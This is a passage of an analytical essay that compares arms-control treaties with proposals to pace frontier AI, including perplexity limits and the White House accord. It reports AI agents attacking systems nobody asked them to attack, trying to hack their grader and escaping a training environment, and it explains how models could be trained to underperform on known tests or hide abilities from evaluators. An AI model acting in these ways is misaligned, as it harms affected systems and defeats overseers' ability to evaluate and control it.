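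The incentives to cut CFCs were unusually good. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated at the time that the treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The agency expected American cuts to bring about $1.4 trillion in benefits even if no other country cut its CFCs. Olson would call this a privileged group, because at least one member stood to gain by acting alone.

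The Montreal Protocol also put holdouts at a disadvantage, whereas a firm that stays out of a cartel profits from the others' restraint. Members may not trade the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so each new member left outsiders with fewer suppliers and customers. Rich countries paid into a fund that covered poorer members' extra costs, which made it cheap for poorer countries to join.

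In 2018 the atmospheric scientist Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one of the chemicals, CFC-11, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or about 25%, since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government stepped up inspections and closed illegal plants. Between 2018 and 2019, global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes a year, more than the earlier rise.

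Outsiders caught the cheating without entering a factory, and it stopped, but they took five or six years to notice it. The ozone layer heals over decades and could absorb that delay, whereas a laboratory that cheated for five years in an AI race would probably have won. The cheats were also small firms breaking Chinese law, and the government lost little by closing them. Stopping the cheating would have been much harder if the government itself had been responsible.

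### The naval treaty and its collapse

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were planning battleships they could hardly afford. The treaty they signed in Washington the next year let the United States and Britain each keep 525,000 tons of battleships and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy accepted 175,000 tons each. The powers scrapped or cancelled dozens of ships and agreed to build almost no new battleships for ten years.

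The Washington Naval Treaty is the best evidence among the four cases that rivals will hold back even when it means giving up an advantage. The United States gave up a building programme with which it could probably have outbuilt everyone else. It did so partly because American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages and knew that Japan would settle for 60% of the American tonnage, although it was publicly demanding 70%. Reading the messages solved Fearon's problem of private information, but only for the American side.

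Competition soon moved to cruisers, a smaller type of warship. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but did not limit how many a country could build, so the navies built many of almost exactly that size. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, closed most of this gap for the three largest navies, but France and Italy did not accept its main limits.

Some countries also cheated on weight, since nobody had a right to inspect the ships. In 1936 an explosion forced the Italian cruiser Gorizia into a dry dock at British Gibraltar, where British officers could see that it was well over the 10,000-ton limit.

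The treaty ended because Japan legally withdrew, not because of cheating. Japan gave two years' notice in December 1934. Since 1922, the army had seized Manchuria, and naval officers who had always resented the 5:5:3 ratio had prevailed over those who thought Japan would lose an unrestricted race. In 1937 Japan began building the battleship Yamato, which was almost twice the old limit of 35,000 tons per ship. Better inspections would not have prevented any of this, because the treaty depended on Japan continuing to want it.

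### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans developing and stockpiling germs as weapons, but it has no inspectors. The treaty required almost no further sacrifice from the United States, which had already ended its offensive programme in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons and did not want to encourage a cheap alternative for weaker states.

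The Soviet Union signed the treaty and was one of the three governments that kept its documents. At about the same time, it secretly expanded its biological weapons programme through a civilian front called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments suspected the truth but learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted to the programme in 1992.

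A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. This amounts to a penalty close to zero in the inspection formula, and no rate of inspection can deter cheating if those caught face no penalty.

Secrecy also made the Soviets distrust the Americans. Ken Alibek, a former senior manager at Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind only when he visited American sites in 1991. Inspections might therefore have removed one Soviet reason to cheat, as well as raising the risk of being caught.

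Governments negotiated for years over adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspections would miss real cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. The concern about missing cheats was reasonable, because a small laboratory can make a dangerous germ with equipment that vaccine makers also use. Most members have probably kept the treaty, but perhaps only because they did not want biological weapons.

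### Nuclear limits after New START

The first American–Soviet limits, in 1972, froze the number of long-range missile launchers but did not limit warheads. Both countries responded by putting several warheads on each missile, and each added thousands of warheads in the following years. Later treaties limited warheads too. The world's stockpile of nuclear warheads fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 today, mainly because these two countries dismantled old weapons after the Cold War.

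New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. The two countries exchanged detailed data and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. A small violation would have gained either side little. A country that secretly deployed another 155 warheads, 10% above the limit, still could not have destroyed all the submarines its rival kept at sea, so the rival could have retaliated. This ability to retaliate is a kind of defence advantage, and it meant that neither side needed to catch every violation.

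Verification under the New START nuclear treaty broke down before the treaty's limits expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would stay within the limits. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to them for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The treaty ended on 5 February 2026 without a successor, and President Trump called for a new and better one instead of an extension. Six days later Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, said that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

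Restraint can evidently continue for a while without inspectors or a legal obligation. But new missiles and submarines take years to build, so neither the United States nor Russia gave up much by promising to wait. Each can also load stored warheads onto missiles it already has, which would be faster and harder to see from space. The United States also wants a future treaty to include China, which is difficult because a limit that suits two roughly equal arsenals does not suit a country that has far fewer weapons and is adding to them.

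### Why successful agreements can mislead

Governments choose which agreements to sign, and they mostly sign those that require little of them. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued this in 1996 against colleagues who had concluded from high rates of compliance that enforcement hardly mattered. States may comply because a treaty requires little more than what they would have done anyway.

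Suppose governments could make 100 agreements to hold back. Fifty would require little sacrifice and last 90% of the time, while the other fifty would require a large sacrifice and last 20% of the time. If governments sign 40 of the easy agreements and 5 of the hard ones, about 37 of the 45 will last, or 82%. Using that figure to predict whether another hard agreement will last would overestimate its chances about fourfold.

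The United States ratified the Montreal Protocol on ozone but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared the American costs and benefits of the two treaties. The estimates for Kyoto put the cost to the United States at about $325 billion and the benefit at about $12 billion. Skilful diplomacy may also have mattered, but the difference in incentives would be enough to explain the different results.

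The record is misleading in other ways too. Some apparent successes may be undiscovered failures. Someone who studied the Biological Weapons Convention in 1978 might have counted the Soviet Union as a success, though it was secretly violating the treaty. Governments also demand inspections mainly where they expect cheating, so treaties with inspections could break down more often than treaties without them, even if every inspection helped.

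Frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at any time, looks more like the cases where holding back meant giving up a lot. If a lead in AI is decisive, the gain from cheating is larger than in any of the four agreements. There are few leading developers, as there were few naval powers, and inspectors can see large data centres much as they could count battleships. But algorithmic progress can happen unseen in ordinary offices, much as germ research stayed hidden. The Washington treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention are therefore better guides than the Montreal Protocol, and neither is encouraging about the long run.

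### From a dropped promise to a call for pacing

In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train or release models above certain levels of capability until it had suitable safeguards, even if it had to pause. This put it in the position of the firm in the payoff table that holds back alone. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Under the revised policy, Anthropic promised to delay only if it was leading the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

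Seven months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for the whole industry to slow down, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

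Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever others did. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law would prevent such agreements. Third, democracies try to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Training would continue throughout, but more slowly.

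A slowdown helps only if people use the extra time. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because AI models then could barely deceive anyone or act on their own, so researchers could not have learned much about those dangers from them. Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he estimates that even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. If Amodei is right that researchers learn most from capable AI models, halting capabilities might slow progress on safety, which is a reason to slow down rather than stop.

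Support came quickly. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI all backed the idea, and that over 1,300 computer scientists put their names to an open letter. In it they asked the US government to back joint work with other countries on the tools that pacing would require. Signing the letter did not commit any laboratory to slowing down.

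In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei still thinks a complete stop is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

He also describes how a single company can spread good practices without any agreement. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few have done so, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in that practice. This works like one of Olson's selective incentives, because only companies that behave well get the reward. The method should work best for practices that recruits or customers can see and that require little sacrifice.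 A laboratory that slowed down for a year might lose researchers who want to work on the most capable models, so competition for recruits could also discourage the restraint that matters most.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

On 30 November, the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They say competition drives progress and keeps any one group from gaining too much power, but they want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a laboratory would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. The proposal leaves open three of the main things that a treaty normally has to settle. As Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter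 than people AI can get*, it does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

The proposed measure is perplexity, which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested eight days earlier. A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a text. A token is a word or part of a word. To score the model, researchers give it text that it has never seen and record the probability p it assigned to each token that actually came next. For N tokens,

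loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N, and perplexity = e^loss.

If a model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 50%, 25%, 50% and 25%, its loss is 1.04 and its perplexity is 2.8. Its average uncertainty is the same as for a choice among 2.8 equally likely options. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

OpenAI measures loss on its own unpublished code. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. A small change in loss can therefore accompany a very large change in what models can do. A limit is hard to choose in advance because nobody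 knows which abilities will appear at 0.70.

Perplexity has an advantage over counting chips because it also reflects better algorithms, which a limit on chips would miss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that researchers at METR welcomed the proposal partly for this reason. Publishing the scores also gave competitors information they could use, so making the proposal put OpenAI at some disadvantage.

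### How a laboratory could satisfy the limit and keep racing

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures on 4 December and offered to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees problems with using it as a limit.

One problem is that losses are hard to compare between laboratories. Each laboratory tests its models on its own code, and some code is easier to predict. Laboratories also divide text into tokens differently, which matters because the loss is an average per token. Suppose the negative logarithms of the probabilities a model gives a document's tokens add up to 1,000. If the document has 1,000 tokens, the loss is 1.00. If the laboratory switches to larger tokens, so that the same document has 800, the loss is 1.25,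 although the model may predict the document as well as before. Since lower losses mean stronger models, a laboratory close to a limit of 0.95 could seem to have moved well away from it.

Laboratories could avoid this by scoring every model per character on the same text. But someone would have to keep the text secret, because a model trained on it would score too well. A laboratory could also make its model look weak by leaving most code out of pretraining and teaching it to the model later.

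Even honest scores leave out everything that happens after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good answers, which can greatly improve its reasoning without changing the loss of the underlying pretrained model. The Rupture Brief cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, that share a loss of about 0.904. A limit on loss would treat them as the same, although GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability.

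History suggests that this gap is large. Mowshowitz points out that in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI's loss hardly changed, except in one larger model. Nearly all of the progress came from later stages of training, so a limit just beyond GPT-4's loss would have allowed almost all of it. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so the same kind of limit would restrict more today, at least until developers adapted to it.

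Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much a limit would slow progress. Among reasoning models with public weights and the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best public models overall (95% confidence interval: 35 to 75%). At that rate, progress that now takes a year would take about 23 months, with a range of 16 to 34 months. Ivanov doubts that the result would carry over directly to the leading laboratories. Under a real limit, they would move people and computing power into reinforcement learning, so halving the pace of progress is closer to the most a limit could achieve than to what it probably would achieve.

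Similarly, limits on battleships in the naval treaties led countries to build more cruisers, and limits on launchers in the nuclear treaties led them to put more warheads on each missile. Those treaties still had some value, because a cruiser was a weaker weapon than a battleship. With AI, by contrast, Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning teaches a model to do whatever scores well, and the agents that tried to hack their grader were trying to get a higher score.

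A measure that can be gamed also damages trust among those who want to comply. Suppose every laboratory reports a loss above the limit, but one of them is improving quickly by other means. Its rivals can see from its products that it is pulling ahead, but they cannot show that it has broken any rule. Laboratories that respect the agreement's purpose then lose ground to one that follows only its wording, and their obvious response is to game the measure too. Negotiators could add tests of finished models, which Pachocki's proposal allows by referring to other measurements. But developers can train a model to do badly on a known test, or leave some of its abilities unused until after the test. Kaplan's answer includes evaluators inside the laboratories, who could see how a company was using its computing power. According to The Rupture Brief, neither of OpenAI's two essays mentions outside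 checks.

Pachocki repeated on 7 December that the industry needed to agree on a stopping point. The two companies thus agree publicly that limits would be useful, but they disagree about what to measure and who should measure it.

### What governments have done

Governments could supply the penalty that these proposals lack. The United States has come closest to using one, though not to enforce an agreed limit. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June executive order that asks developers to give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The scheme is officially voluntary, but in the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for 19 days. A government can therefore stop the sale of a model within days,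 but the laboratory can still use the model for its own research, which is where recursive self-improvement would happen.

On 29 September Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control in the accord: internal monitoring of models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal duties and sets no limit on speed or capability.

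Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Amodei said it was only "a start". On the day of the signing, OpenAI presented products designed to make AI more independent, and news came out that Anthropic had told potential investors that it might be worth more than $2 trillion and that its technology could pose existential risks. Signing did not require anyone to slow down. The accord may still be useful later, because outside auditors who already work inside each company could check compliance with a stricter rule.

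The president has shown little support for stricter rules. In November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced systems, but Congress has not passed it. A national ban would also face Bostrom's objection that competition returns at the next level up, unless other countries adopted it too.

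China has called for international cooperation on AI for some years, and in July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation to promote it. He emphasised sharing the technology widely, which is compatible with safety standards but is not an offer to slow down. In his second essay, Amodei welcomes a new hotline on which the United States and China can report AI incidents to each other. The hotline could prevent some of the false alarms that make sabotage tempting. But the United States and the Soviet Union opened a hotline in 1963 and did not agree on their first limits on long-range missiles until nine years later.

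No Chinese company signed the White House accord, and Amodei wants the United States to keep restricting China's access to chips while seeking its cooperation on safety. These aims partly conflict. Export controls help preserve an American lead, which makes it safer for American laboratories to slow down. But a permanent limit that keeps China behind would resemble the 5:5:3 ratio that Japan accepted when it was weaker and abandoned when its leaders thought they could do better.

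### What restraint has cost the laboratories so far

The laboratories have begun to act as well as make proposals. OpenAI says that it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped its closed training environment, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has delayed training too. Parekh (2026) gives the details in *AI*, a newsletter post. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. It has also started working with the embedded evaluators it promised in September.

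These steps are real but small compared with what the companies say is necessary. Six weeks is about a ninth of the shorter delay Amodei thought could greatly reduce the risk, and the 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require. Investors did not seem to regard the steps as very costly. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, though the rise could have had many other causes.

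OpenAI's pause is also weaker evidence of restraint than it may seem, because a company whose agent has just escaped has good selfish reasons to find the fault before continuing, whatever its rivals do. A company giving up an advantage it could safely have taken would be stronger evidence. Anthropic's delay comes closer, but it is unilateral, like the promise Anthropic dropped in February, and the company can end it whenever it likes. No competitor has publicly agreed to slow down in return.

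The naval powers of 1922 agreed on numerical limits and then destroyed ships they had already paid for, where their rivals could see it. The leading AI laboratories have not gone that far. They have said they are willing to accept limits, and two report having slowed down briefly. But they have not yet agreed on a numerical limit, and no outsider has confirmed that any of them gave up a lead it could have kept.
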